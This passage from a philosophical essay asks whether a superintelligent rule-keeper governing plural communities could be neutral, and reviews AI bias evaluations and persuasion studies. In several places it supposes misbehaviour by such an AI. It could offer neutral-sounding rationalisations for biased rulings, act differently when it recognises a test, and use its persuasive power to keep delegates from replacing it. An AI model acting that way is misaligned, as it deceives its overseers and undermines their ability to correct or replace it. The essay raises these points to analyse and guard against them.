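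The rule-keeper could avoid forecasting, but then it couldn't judge whether a rule prevents disputes, because that requires predicting how people will behave under it. It might predict only disputes and not membership, but the two are closely linked because people often leave after a quarrel. Ignorance can also be a fault, as when the school in Zellentin's example chose red uniforms without asking anyone.

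### A lottery, a vote or a fixed procedure

When neutral reasons don't settle which rule to choose, the rule-keeper can hold a lottery. It then can't act on a preference for the city, provided somebody else draws up the list of rules. If the list also includes one week's and two weeks' notice, and both have much the same effect as leaving at once, the city's preferred result has a three in five chance instead of one in three. Letting each community nominate one rule would largely remove this bias. But lotteries also favour large communities, which can survive a run of bad luck. If a community loses 60 members with each lost draw, four losses in a row, which have a one in sixteen chance if the odds are even, would leave the farm with 460 members and might force it to close its school, while the same losses would leave the city with 1,060.

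A vote gives the decision to the people who must live with it, but the result depends on the voting method. Suppose everyone votes for the rule that would most enlarge their own community. If each person has one vote, the city's 1,300 residents outvote the other 1,000 people, and leavers may go at once. If each community has one vote and they compare the rules two at a time, a month's notice beats each other rule by two votes to one. Voting by head favours the largest community, while voting by community, like dividing land by community, favours ways of life whose communities can easily split. The communities also need the rule-keeper's forecasts to know which rule would enlarge them most. If the rule-keeper withholds the forecasts, only it can predict who will win under each voting method.

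The rule-keeper could instead follow a fixed procedure, such as keeping the existing rule whenever the reasons are equal, but that favours communities that did well under the old rules. It could also choose the rule under which the worst-hit community loses least, but the result depends on how losses are measured. If it counts people, it chooses a month's notice, under which the farm loses 100 members. Those 100 are 14 per cent of the farm, so if it compares percentages it chooses the fixed day, under which the city loses about 12 per cent of its members. This procedure also relies on a limited form of neutrality of effect to settle what neutral aims could not.

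With good enough forecasts, the rule-keeper could also foresee which communities each procedure would favour, so choosing a procedure raises the same problem. The problem goes away only if people who can't foresee the results choose the procedure, before anyone knows which disputes are coming. The rule-keeper couldn't safely advise them. This arrangement would resemble Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that the ignorance would be real.

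### Where a trained system's aim lies

Patten's distinction between a policy's aim and its justification assumes that lawmakers have aims that somebody could in principle discover. It is unclear where to look for the aim of a trained AI system. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further by rewarding the responses they prefer. They also write instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation. The rule-keeper's aim could lie in its instructions, in what its developers rewarded, or in the dispositions it actually learned.

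Suppose the rule-keeper has instructions to favour no way of life. During training, city residents grade its practice rulings and unintentionally give higher marks to those that make leaving easier. The system may then learn to side with leavers in close cases. The instructions are neutral and nobody intended to favour the city, but the farm will lose cases that it might have won before a neutral judge.

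Companies already try to shape a model's aims through both instructions and training. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the system prompt to tell Claude to provide balanced information on political questions, though the company warns that this is not foolproof. In training, Anthropic also rewards responses that fit a list of character traits, including answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. Its July 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, compares political even-handedness with and without the system prompt. The largest improvement over Opus 4.8 appeared without the system prompt, so the new model's dispositions had changed.

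The rule-keeper's stated reasons can't establish whether its aims are neutral. If its developers rewarded neutral-sounding explanations, it may give one for a ruling that came from its preference for people who leave their communities. Human judges rationalise too, but a superintelligence could probably find a weighty neutral justification for almost any ruling. Patten's wording requires only that suitable reasons could support a policy, so nearly everything the rule-keeper did would count as neutral. The communities should care most about its dispositions, because these determine how it rules when its instructions leave a case open.

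### The swap test

A swap test examines these dispositions without relying on the reasons the system gives. The tester takes a dispute between two communities, makes them exchange places, and checks whether the ruling changes:

1. The farm paid to train a nurse who now wants to move to the city. It asks her to repay the cost, and the rule-keeper refuses the request.
2. The tester writes the same case again, but now the city paid for the training and the nurse wants to move to the farm.
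3. If the rule-keeper now orders her to repay the cost, the identity of the communities has made a difference that the facts don't justify.

More generally, let R(A, B, f) be the ruling when community A makes a claim against community B and the facts are f. The test requires that

R(A, B, f) = R(B, A, f).

An AI system may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to run both versions many times and compare how often the claimant wins. A human judge would remember the first case, but the tester can give the second version to a fresh copy of the AI system, which makes the system easier to test in this respect.

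The test misses rules that apply to everyone but burden only one community. A rule-keeper could pass by fining horse-drawn carts equally in the city and on the farm, even though the city has no carts. It could also pass while always siding with people who leave a community, even if far more people leave the farm than join it. Some disputes also have no clear equivalent in the other community. If a farmer misses a hearing because it falls on her sabbath, the tester must find an equally good reason for a city resident to miss one. A concert seems too trivial and a funeral too serious, and choosing something in between means comparing the two ways of life. A superintelligence might also recognise the test and rule differently in real cases.

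### Fisher and colleagues on impossibility

Research on neutrality in present AI systems has mostly examined how chatbots answer political questions. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no AI system can fully achieve it:

- Nobody can discuss a political topic without taking some kind of position, and neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility.
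- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is a political position too.
- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully check whether a decision is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the decision-maker's intentions are partly hidden.
- The people who supply training data and feedback have biases. Models also choose their words partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

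This argument combines neutrality of effect, in its point about doing nothing, with neutrality of justification, in its point about tolerance. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that neutral justification may be possible if we accept that it depends on particular values. That is close to Patten's position, and it makes their title stronger than their argument. A superintelligence would also weaken the point about checking, because its forecasts could make consequences much less uncertain, while its intentions would be at least as hard to verify as a person's.

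Following Raz's view that neutrality comes in degrees, Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating it.

| Applies to | Technique | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The system declines to answer | People may not learn something important, such as their rights |
| One answer | Avoidance | It gives related information without answering | The information can confuse people or hint at a view |
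| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | It labels its answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats different users and similar topics alike | It ignores individual needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's bias | It may reinforce what people already think |
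| One system | System transparency | Developers document its biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People choose among systems with different biases | Some of the systems may spread misinformation |

Few of these would suit a rule-keeper. If it refuses to rule on who owns a field, whoever occupies the field keeps it. It can't reflect both sides' views in one ruling, and several rule-keepers with different biases couldn't all have the final say. Uniform neutrality would suit a rule-keeper best, because it is close to what a swap test checks. With transparency, the communities would at least know which biases to watch for.

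Fisher and colleagues also decided which technique suited each kind of question, then checked which techniques four chatbots used. On political opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3 per cent of its answers, while Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side in about 8 per cent and DeepSeek's R1 in about 21 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious. It presented several views in 68.8 per cent of its answers about rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted direct answers.

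These results measure neutrality of treatment by the researchers' own standard, which takes universal rights as settled. The farm's elders might dispute that. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and agreed with a human check on only 75 per cent of a small sample. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Anthropic's 2025 test resembles a swap test. It gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, then compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the answers. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. Anthropic ran the test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama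 4.

The comparison was not entirely equal, because the Claude, Grok and Llama models had system prompts and the other two did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, including its own. When Anthropic tried GPT-5 as a grader, the two graders agreed on even-handedness in 92 per cent of cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair of answers when one of them sounded helpful but didn't fulfil the request.

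Later Claude models have scored similarly or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly in tasks such as writing persuasive essays, where the older model more often made a fuller case for one side or attached warnings to only one side.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier ones, and that strongly charged liberal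 questions caused the most bias. It estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

Both companies mainly measure neutrality of treatment, meaning how a model treats each side rather than how it affects people's opinions. Some independent checks have been less favourable. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. Anthropic's 2026 post names three outside organisations helping to review its models' behaviour in political conversations, but gives no findings from them.

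### Neutrality as balanced approval

A much larger independent study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), asked people on both sides of an issue to judge the same responses. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. A response is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other response would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The study defines the neutral response as the one on this frontier with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|.

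They chose 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten questions about each from Reddit posts. Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each perspective. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval across all the issues.

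| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative answer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal answer | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's usual answers show why equal approval isn't enough. They pleased both sides almost equally, but the balanced answers pleased both sides more. The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60 per cent of the issues. On average, each side's approval of it was less than 10 per cent below its approval of an answer that took its own side, although on abortion conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower. Stray and colleagues describe approval above 0.60 on both sides as high, but even the balanced answers averaged below 0.75,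 the score for "agree" on their scale.

Equal approval from readers on both sides is a narrow kind of neutrality of effect. It doesn't show whether an answer makes a way of life more popular or easier to live by. It also can't show what a system aims at, since a system could win equal approval by flattering both sides.

Different measures can also rank models differently. GPT-5 scored far better than Llama 4 on Anthropic's test, but in the approval study the newer GPT 5.4 had a slightly larger gap between the two sides than Llama did. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that researchers should keep conflicting measures, because each captures what some people mean by neutrality, and dropping one leaves those people out.

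### From answers to rulings

Tests of chatbot answers show very little about how an AI system would enforce rules. A chatbot can give each side a paragraph, but a rule-keeper has to decide whether the nurse repays the cost of her training, and the losing side will probably disapprove. Anthropic's test also evaluates one answer to one short request at a time, but a community may lose a long series of disputes. A model could write equally good essays for and against the exit right and still rule for the city every time.

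*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) comes somewhat closer, as it studies AI systems that make decisions. It tests nine leading models in three simulated jobs where each had to choose between two defensible actions. In one, a system that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario, with different wording but the same morally relevant facts, and set the stakes at five increasing levels. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

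Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently across all three scenarios. These results cast doubt on whether present models have stable aims that could be neutral, though the study didn't test neutrality itself. A superintelligence might be far more consistent, but nobody has one to test. A swap test of present models would need many wordings of each case, because a ruling that seems to favour the city may depend only on how someone phrased the farm's claim.

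## Which ways of life a superintelligent rule-keeper would advantage or erode

Suppose a superintelligent rule-keeper passes every swap test and the framework rules stay as they were under a human one. The communities would still notice a difference, because human officials miss most small breaches, disagree about what words mean, have little to give away, need sleep and eventually lose office.

### Enforcement without gaps

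How much a rule burdens a community depends on how often somebody enforces it. Suppose the rule-keeper bans horse-drawn carts from a shared road and fines offenders 10, and a farmer saves 3 on each trip by cart. If inspectors stop one cart in twenty, the fines cost him 0.5 a trip on average, so he keeps using the road. If a superintelligence enforces the same law and sees every cart, the fines cost him 10 a trip, so he stops, and the farm loses its way to market.

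Some exemptions also begin when somebody breaks a rule. The Amish fathers in *Yoder* won theirs after refusing to obey Wisconsin's school law. A superintelligence could prevent breaches instead of punishing them, for example by closing a gate whenever a cart approaches. The farmers would then have to argue for an exemption without years of safe driving as evidence.

Those who suffer from unreported breaches gain the most. A young woman whose brothers threaten her whenever she packs a bag can leave the farm. The farmers, whose faith forbids fighting, also gain because they no longer need to fear raiders.

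Weak enforcement leaves communities built on martial honour or self-reliance some room to live by those values, and a superintelligent rule-keeper would remove it. In two mountain valleys, for example, young men might prove their courage by stealing each other's cattle, while the elders return the animals and arrange the peace. The ban on force already forbids this, but a human rule-keeper three days' ride away seldom hears about it. A superintelligence would stop every raid, so the young men couldn't show their courage and the elders would have no peace to make. A settler who believes that free people defend their own homes would have a similar complaint if the rule-keeper always stopped attackers before the settler could act.

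Perfect enforcement ends tolerated evasion almost by definition. How much this would hurt is harder to judge, because evasion leaves few records and nobody knows how many close-knit communities rely on it. The rule-keeper could also soften its penalties. A fine of 0.5 imposed every time costs the farmer as much, on average, as a one-in-twenty chance of a fine of 10. But he would then be paying to live by his faith, which he may resent more than the old risk. Softer penalties don't help the valleys if the rule-keeper physically prevents the raids.

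Another remedy is for the rule-keeper to leave disputes to the communities and act only when one of them complains. The valleys could keep raiding as long as both were content. This disadvantages weak communities that fear revenge for complaining, and people who have no say in whether their community complains, such as a herdsman injured by raiders. The rule-keeper can't wait for a community's complaint before enforcing the exit right, because the elders would be judging their own case. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals for life after advanced AI, notes that exit rights hold only if some higher authority can override every community, and that nobody can exit from that authority. Kukathas made a similar complaint about Nozick's state, but people can sometimes flee a human state.

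### One reading of every rule

Framework rules depend on words such as "coercion" and "consent", and human judges disagree about words like these. American and European courts reached different results on ritual slaughter, and the US Supreme Court changed its approach to religious exemptions between *Yoder* and *Smith*. A community that loses in one court can appeal, move, or wait for the judges to retire. It would have none of these options if a single superintelligence applied one reading everywhere and was never replaced.

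Reasonable people could answer each of the questions below either way, and each answer helps somebody.

| Question | Who gains if the answer is yes | Who gains if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does shunning count as coercion? | People who leave strict communities | Strict communities |
| Can a person consent to a vow that binds her for life? | Monastic orders and warrior brotherhoods | People who change their minds |
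| Can two willing people consent to a duel? | Communities built on martial honour | People who fear the shame of refusing |
| Does consent require knowledge of other ways of life? | The open city | Communities that keep outside media away |

According to the survey, people in ordinary politics already argue over whether intervening in religious education or family customs protects individuals or disrespects their community, and the line may be even harder to draw when the intervening agent is far more capable than the community.

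Suppose ten independent courts each have an even chance of treating shunning as coercion. The chance that all ten do so is about one in a thousand, so strict communities can almost certainly find somewhere to live that allows it. With a single court, they have an even chance of losing everywhere. But that also gives the people they shun an even chance of being protected everywhere, which ten courts would almost never provide. A single court also helps small communities that can't afford to fight the same case repeatedly.

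A machine with the final say on what rules mean erodes sacred authority even when it rules in a community's favour. If the community's elders believe that scripture determines what a vow means, scripture loses some of its authority when the machine rules that their vows are valid, because the machine could have ruled otherwise.

These effects follow only if a superintelligence settles on one reading. Present models don't, because, as Libert and colleagues found, rewording a case can change their choices. A superintelligence might also revise its reading over time, as courts do, though the change would affect every community at once.

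Appointing several rule-keepers would restore some variety. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at several AI companies, recommends "polycentric governance", in which many legitimate bodies oversee AI systems. This could mean that each community chooses its own rule-keeper. But if the elders make the choice, the young woman who wants to leave gets a judge they picked. Communities with different rule-keepers would also need a way to decide whose reading of the rules applies in a dispute between them, and the stronger community may insist on its own. Ten systems trained on much the same text might also give the same rulings on shunning, in which case having several would add no protection.

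### Material abundance

The commune exists partly because pooling incomes protects people who turn out to earn little. In the earlier example, nine members earn 20 each, one earns 120, and everyone receives 30, so sharing raises the income of nine members by half. Suppose a superintelligence produces enough to give everyone another 1,000 a year. Sharing now raises the nine members' incomes from 1,020 to 1,030, or by about 1 per cent. The tenth member could once quadruple her income by leaving, but now she would gain only about 9 per cent. The commune has lost most of its economic purpose and the main economic threat to it, so it will last if its members like living as equals.

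Abundance could affect churches differently. In Iannaccone's account, half-hearted members come partly for help in hard times. If hard times end, many of them may leave, and the church will be smaller but more devoted. Farmers can still raise a neighbour's barn together by hand, but they will know that the rule-keeper could have built it by evening. People who value self-reliance lose the most, because they can refuse the rule-keeper's grain but can't make their survival depend on their own harvest again.

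On the other hand, strict communities can isolate themselves more easily when nobody has to work outside for wages. The nearest evidence comes from the kibbutzim, where richer communities lost fewer members. But much of their wealth was common property that members gave up by leaving, whereas people keep individual payments if they leave. The kibbutzim were also only somewhat richer than their neighbours, so they are a weak guide to a world in which nobody needs to work.

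Some goods stay scarce no matter how much machines produce. *Mapping Positive Visions* gives the example of two groups that claim the same holy site. The standard answer is a lottery, but believers may reject a lottery as firmly as they would reject losing, because winning by chance wouldn't show that God gave them the site. Honour is also scarce when it depends on rank, because not everyone can be the bravest.

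The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic about abundance. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes a "viatopia", a temporary stage from which a society has good prospects of reaching one of the best possible futures, even though nobody can yet describe that future. He extends Rawls's idea of primary goods from people to societies and suggests "societal primary goods" that would help a society whatever its aims, including material abundance, technological capability and the ability to avoid war.

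Nagel's objection to Rawls applies here almost unchanged. Abundance and technology are useful for most ambitions, but a community that wants freedom from machines, or believes that hardship forms character, has little use for them. MacAskill could reply that such a community is free to refuse the machines while others use them. That freedom protects the farmers' tools and routines, but their children give up more by staying as the city grows richer.

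### An adviser that is always awake

A rule-keeper has to answer questions about its rules. A girl in a religious farming community who asks how to leave may next ask whether the elders are right about God, and a superintelligence can answer her privately at any hour. Elders and clergy have always had competitors, but seldom one that knows their scriptures better than they do and has time for everyone.

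*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and human experts persuade people. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with either an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. The human experts included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems shifted them by another 4.6 points. In the first two experiments combined, 48 per cent of people who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

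After practicing with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still did worse than it did. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without that restriction, its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

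These results show that AI can out-argue skilled strangers in writing, but not that it can out-argue a person's own family. Nobody in the experiments was defending a faith or speaking to someone they had helped to raise. AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue, so believers who have been taught their faith well may be harder to persuade. The researchers had also told the systems to persuade, which a neutral rule-keeper wouldn't try to do. That difference may matter less than it seems, because the systems persuaded mainly by providing information, which an honest adviser also does.

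The adviser can weaken sacred authority even when it agrees with the elders. If the girl asks whether the elders are right and the adviser says yes, she may begin to obey them because the adviser said they were right. Oral traditions and silent religious orders are also disadvantaged because they have little to offer in a typed conversation. The open city loses almost nothing. The missionaries could gain much if they were free to send AI persuaders, although their rivals could do the same.

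Traditions that people follow mostly out of habit may fare worse than strict ones. *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here’s How to Survive* urges people to be "a little bit fanatical" about preserving what they love. Nobody has tested this advice, but it fits what Sosis and Bressler found about demanding religious communes.

A community could also have its own AI adviser. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities to be able to customise AI systems, and they distinguish guidance that people authorise from goals that others define for them. A small church that can't find a teacher for its old liturgical language might have its adviser teach it patiently. But when the elders customise the adviser, the girl hasn't authorised its guidance. The farm can't have an adviser without accepting the kind of machine it exists to avoid.

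The farmers would prefer a rule-keeper that stays out of sight, gives no advice, owns no visible machines, and appears only when somebody invokes a right. This would disadvantage anyone who doesn't know they have a right to invoke, and people elsewhere who would have liked its help with an illness. It would do very little for the settler, who doesn't want a guardian, visible or not. *Mapping Positive Visions* also expresses doubt that an arrangement in which AI solves only the obvious problems would last.

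### Shields that become traps

A community that fears outside persuasion may try to keep it out. The economist Robin Hanson divides the design of a utopia into its "garden" (internal life), its "wall" (dealings with outsiders) and its "world" (the larger order it belongs to). Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, builds on this scheme to describe what might happen to many communities after advanced AI arrives. In Ramsahoye's account, the outcome depends on communities' integrity (how well they preserve their cultures) and permeability (how easily people and ideas cross their borders).

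| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures preserve themselves well** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: every community seals itself off, and nobody can leave | Meta-utopian uplift: many distinct cultures last, and people can move between them |
| **Cultures preserve themselves badly** | Cultural collapse: communities lose their identity and nothing new replaces it | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads until it has displaced the rest |

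Ramsahoye hopes for uplift but thinks that advanced AI could push communities towards any of the other outcomes. Propaganda tailored to each reader's weaknesses may spread a culture faster than any missionary, and a filter that reads every incoming message could block outside ideas more thoroughly than any human censor.

Aaron Aggarwal's part of the paper describes a "symmetry problem", in which the shields that protect a community's culture also trap its members. If the farm filters outside media, it keeps out both manipulation and the news that people elsewhere live differently. Weaker shields let members learn and leave, but expose the community to takeover. Aggarwal thinks the problem can be solved only if shields can be selective, and treats this as an open question.

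Part of the problem comes from covering people and ideas with a single measure. A community could block broadcasts and still let anyone leave, as Alexander proposes for UniGov. This helps, but people can't use an exit they don't know about. Suppose that 150 of the 300 people who left the farm had first heard about the city on a hidden radio. A perfect filter might have kept them at home even if no elder forbade them to go. The rule-keeper could require every shield to let through a short, factual notice about the right to exit. Even that would be too much for a community that regards all outside messages as corrupting, but it would burden the farm much less than opening its borders.

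The four outcomes aren't forecasts, and Ramsahoye gives no probabilities for them. They also leave out differences between communities. Under the same open borders, the Amish might keep their culture while the commune lost its own.

Ramsahoye's proposals would disadvantage cultures with strong universalist or expansionist tendencies by containing them, and by excluding or even eliminating them if defences against their influence fail. The missionary movement is universalist but uses only persuasion, so its treatment would depend on whether the rule-keeper sees it as an ordinary competitor or as a threat. *Mapping Positive Visions*, by contrast, says that liberal pluralists would accept everyone freely converging on one view, and would object only if competition or the spread of ideas had in effect forced them into it. If AI is very persuasive, it may be hard to tell whether a choice was free.

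Ramsahoye also suggests a "moral parliament" in which AI systems represent each culture. This might help communities that have good arguments but lack skilled speakers. It would suit the farmers badly, because they want to live without machines and would be represented by one.

The rule-keeper could instead protect vulnerable communities directly, by guaranteeing each a minimum of land and funds and limiting how outsiders may approach its members. This would burden the missionaries, who would lose listeners, and whoever funds the guarantee. It would also disadvantage communities left off the list of protected ones, including those that don't exist yet. If the farm qualifies because it uses simple tools, a farmer who tries a tractor endangers everyone's protection, so the guarantee would discourage members from making changes they might otherwise choose.

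Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* gives a reason to take that last drawback seriously. It criticises MacAskill's later proposal to give less value to additional lives that are alike. Variety matters, it argues, because people discover what is worth wanting by living differently, so a planner who preserves variety for its own sake has misunderstood why it is valuable. This is a good argument against keeping communities as exhibits. But it draws on Mill's praise of "experiments in living", which is not how the farm's elders see their own way of life.

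### Permanence

A superintelligence might enforce the same rules for thousands of years, long enough for small effects to become large. In an earlier example, a lesson about other ways of life reduced the commune's growth factor per generation from 1.02 to 0.9. A commune of 300 people would shrink to 243 after two generations, and a human government might well notice and drop the lesson by then. If the lesson stayed in place for twenty generations, or about five hundred years, the commune would have about 36 people.

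Permanence would seem to favour communities with large families that keep most of their children. The columnist Ross Douthat reports Hanson's view that falling birth rates may leave the world to "insular cultures like Mennonites, Amish, and Haredim", the last of whom are strictly Orthodox Jews. But such growth can't continue for ever. If 85 per cent of the farm's children stayed in every generation, its 1,000 members would become about 135 billion after twenty generations, so long before then its families would have to shrink or more of its children would have to leave. We can reasonably expect small biases to accumulate, but we can't reasonably predict which community will be largest in five hundred years.

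Ways of life that depend on a future change in the rules lose as soon as the rules become permanent. A people whose valley was seized by the city before the ban on force can no longer hope to retake it under a weaker government. People who see conquest as the highest form of courage also lose hope of a government too weak to stop them. Nozick's missionary utopians accept the framework because they expect to win everyone over eventually. They may lose heart too, since a rule-keeper with good forecasts might be able to tell them that they won't succeed.

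MacAskill's viatopia is meant to avoid premature commitments. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a version of his essay with notes, defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best feasible future scores 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it and a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth nothing has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. MacAskill suggests that such a society should keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

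Keeping futures open is in tension with making the arrangements stable, because whatever keeps everyone's options open must itself be hard to change. *Mapping Positive Visions* asks what would prevent a waypoint like this from becoming permanent, and who would decide that the reflection was finished. One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested that it should never finish and that society should always keep its options open. That would suit the open city, but communities that believe they already have the truth would live permanently under an arrangement designed for people who are still looking for it.

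Encouraging reflection isn't neutral either, since the farm's elders regard some kinds of reflection as temptation. MacAskill doesn't claim it's neutral. He associates liberal neutrality with solving problems piece by piece, which he finds insufficient for the arrival of superintelligence. He also says that Nozick's framework could count as a viatopia, and that in his own version of the idea, people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time. The societies that lost would have to accept that people's free choices were a good way to judge them.

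Some writers would rather delay permanent arrangements than try to design them well. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends postponing events that could force civilisation onto a single path. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040 and keep the transition reversible in the meantime. Delay gives communities time to object, but it also postpones abundance that poorer communities may badly need.

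If a superintelligent rule-keeper is already in place, the communities could renegotiate its rules every 25 years. This would give a say to new ways of life and to those that the old rules had harmed. But communities that had shrunk since the last round would have less to bargain with when they most needed a change. If each person had one vote, the farming community could outvote the city within a generation, provided most of its children stayed. Renegotiation also makes the old terms less secure for anyone who relied on them. The farmers accepted the exit right in return for an army, and every 25 years somebody could ask them to make further concessions for it. Communities that regard law as God's command can't bargain over it.

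The rule-keeper would have to stay out of these talks, since a system that can out-argue champion debaters could probably persuade the delegates to keep it. The delegates would also need to know that it would step down if they voted to replace it, and they might not find out until they tried.
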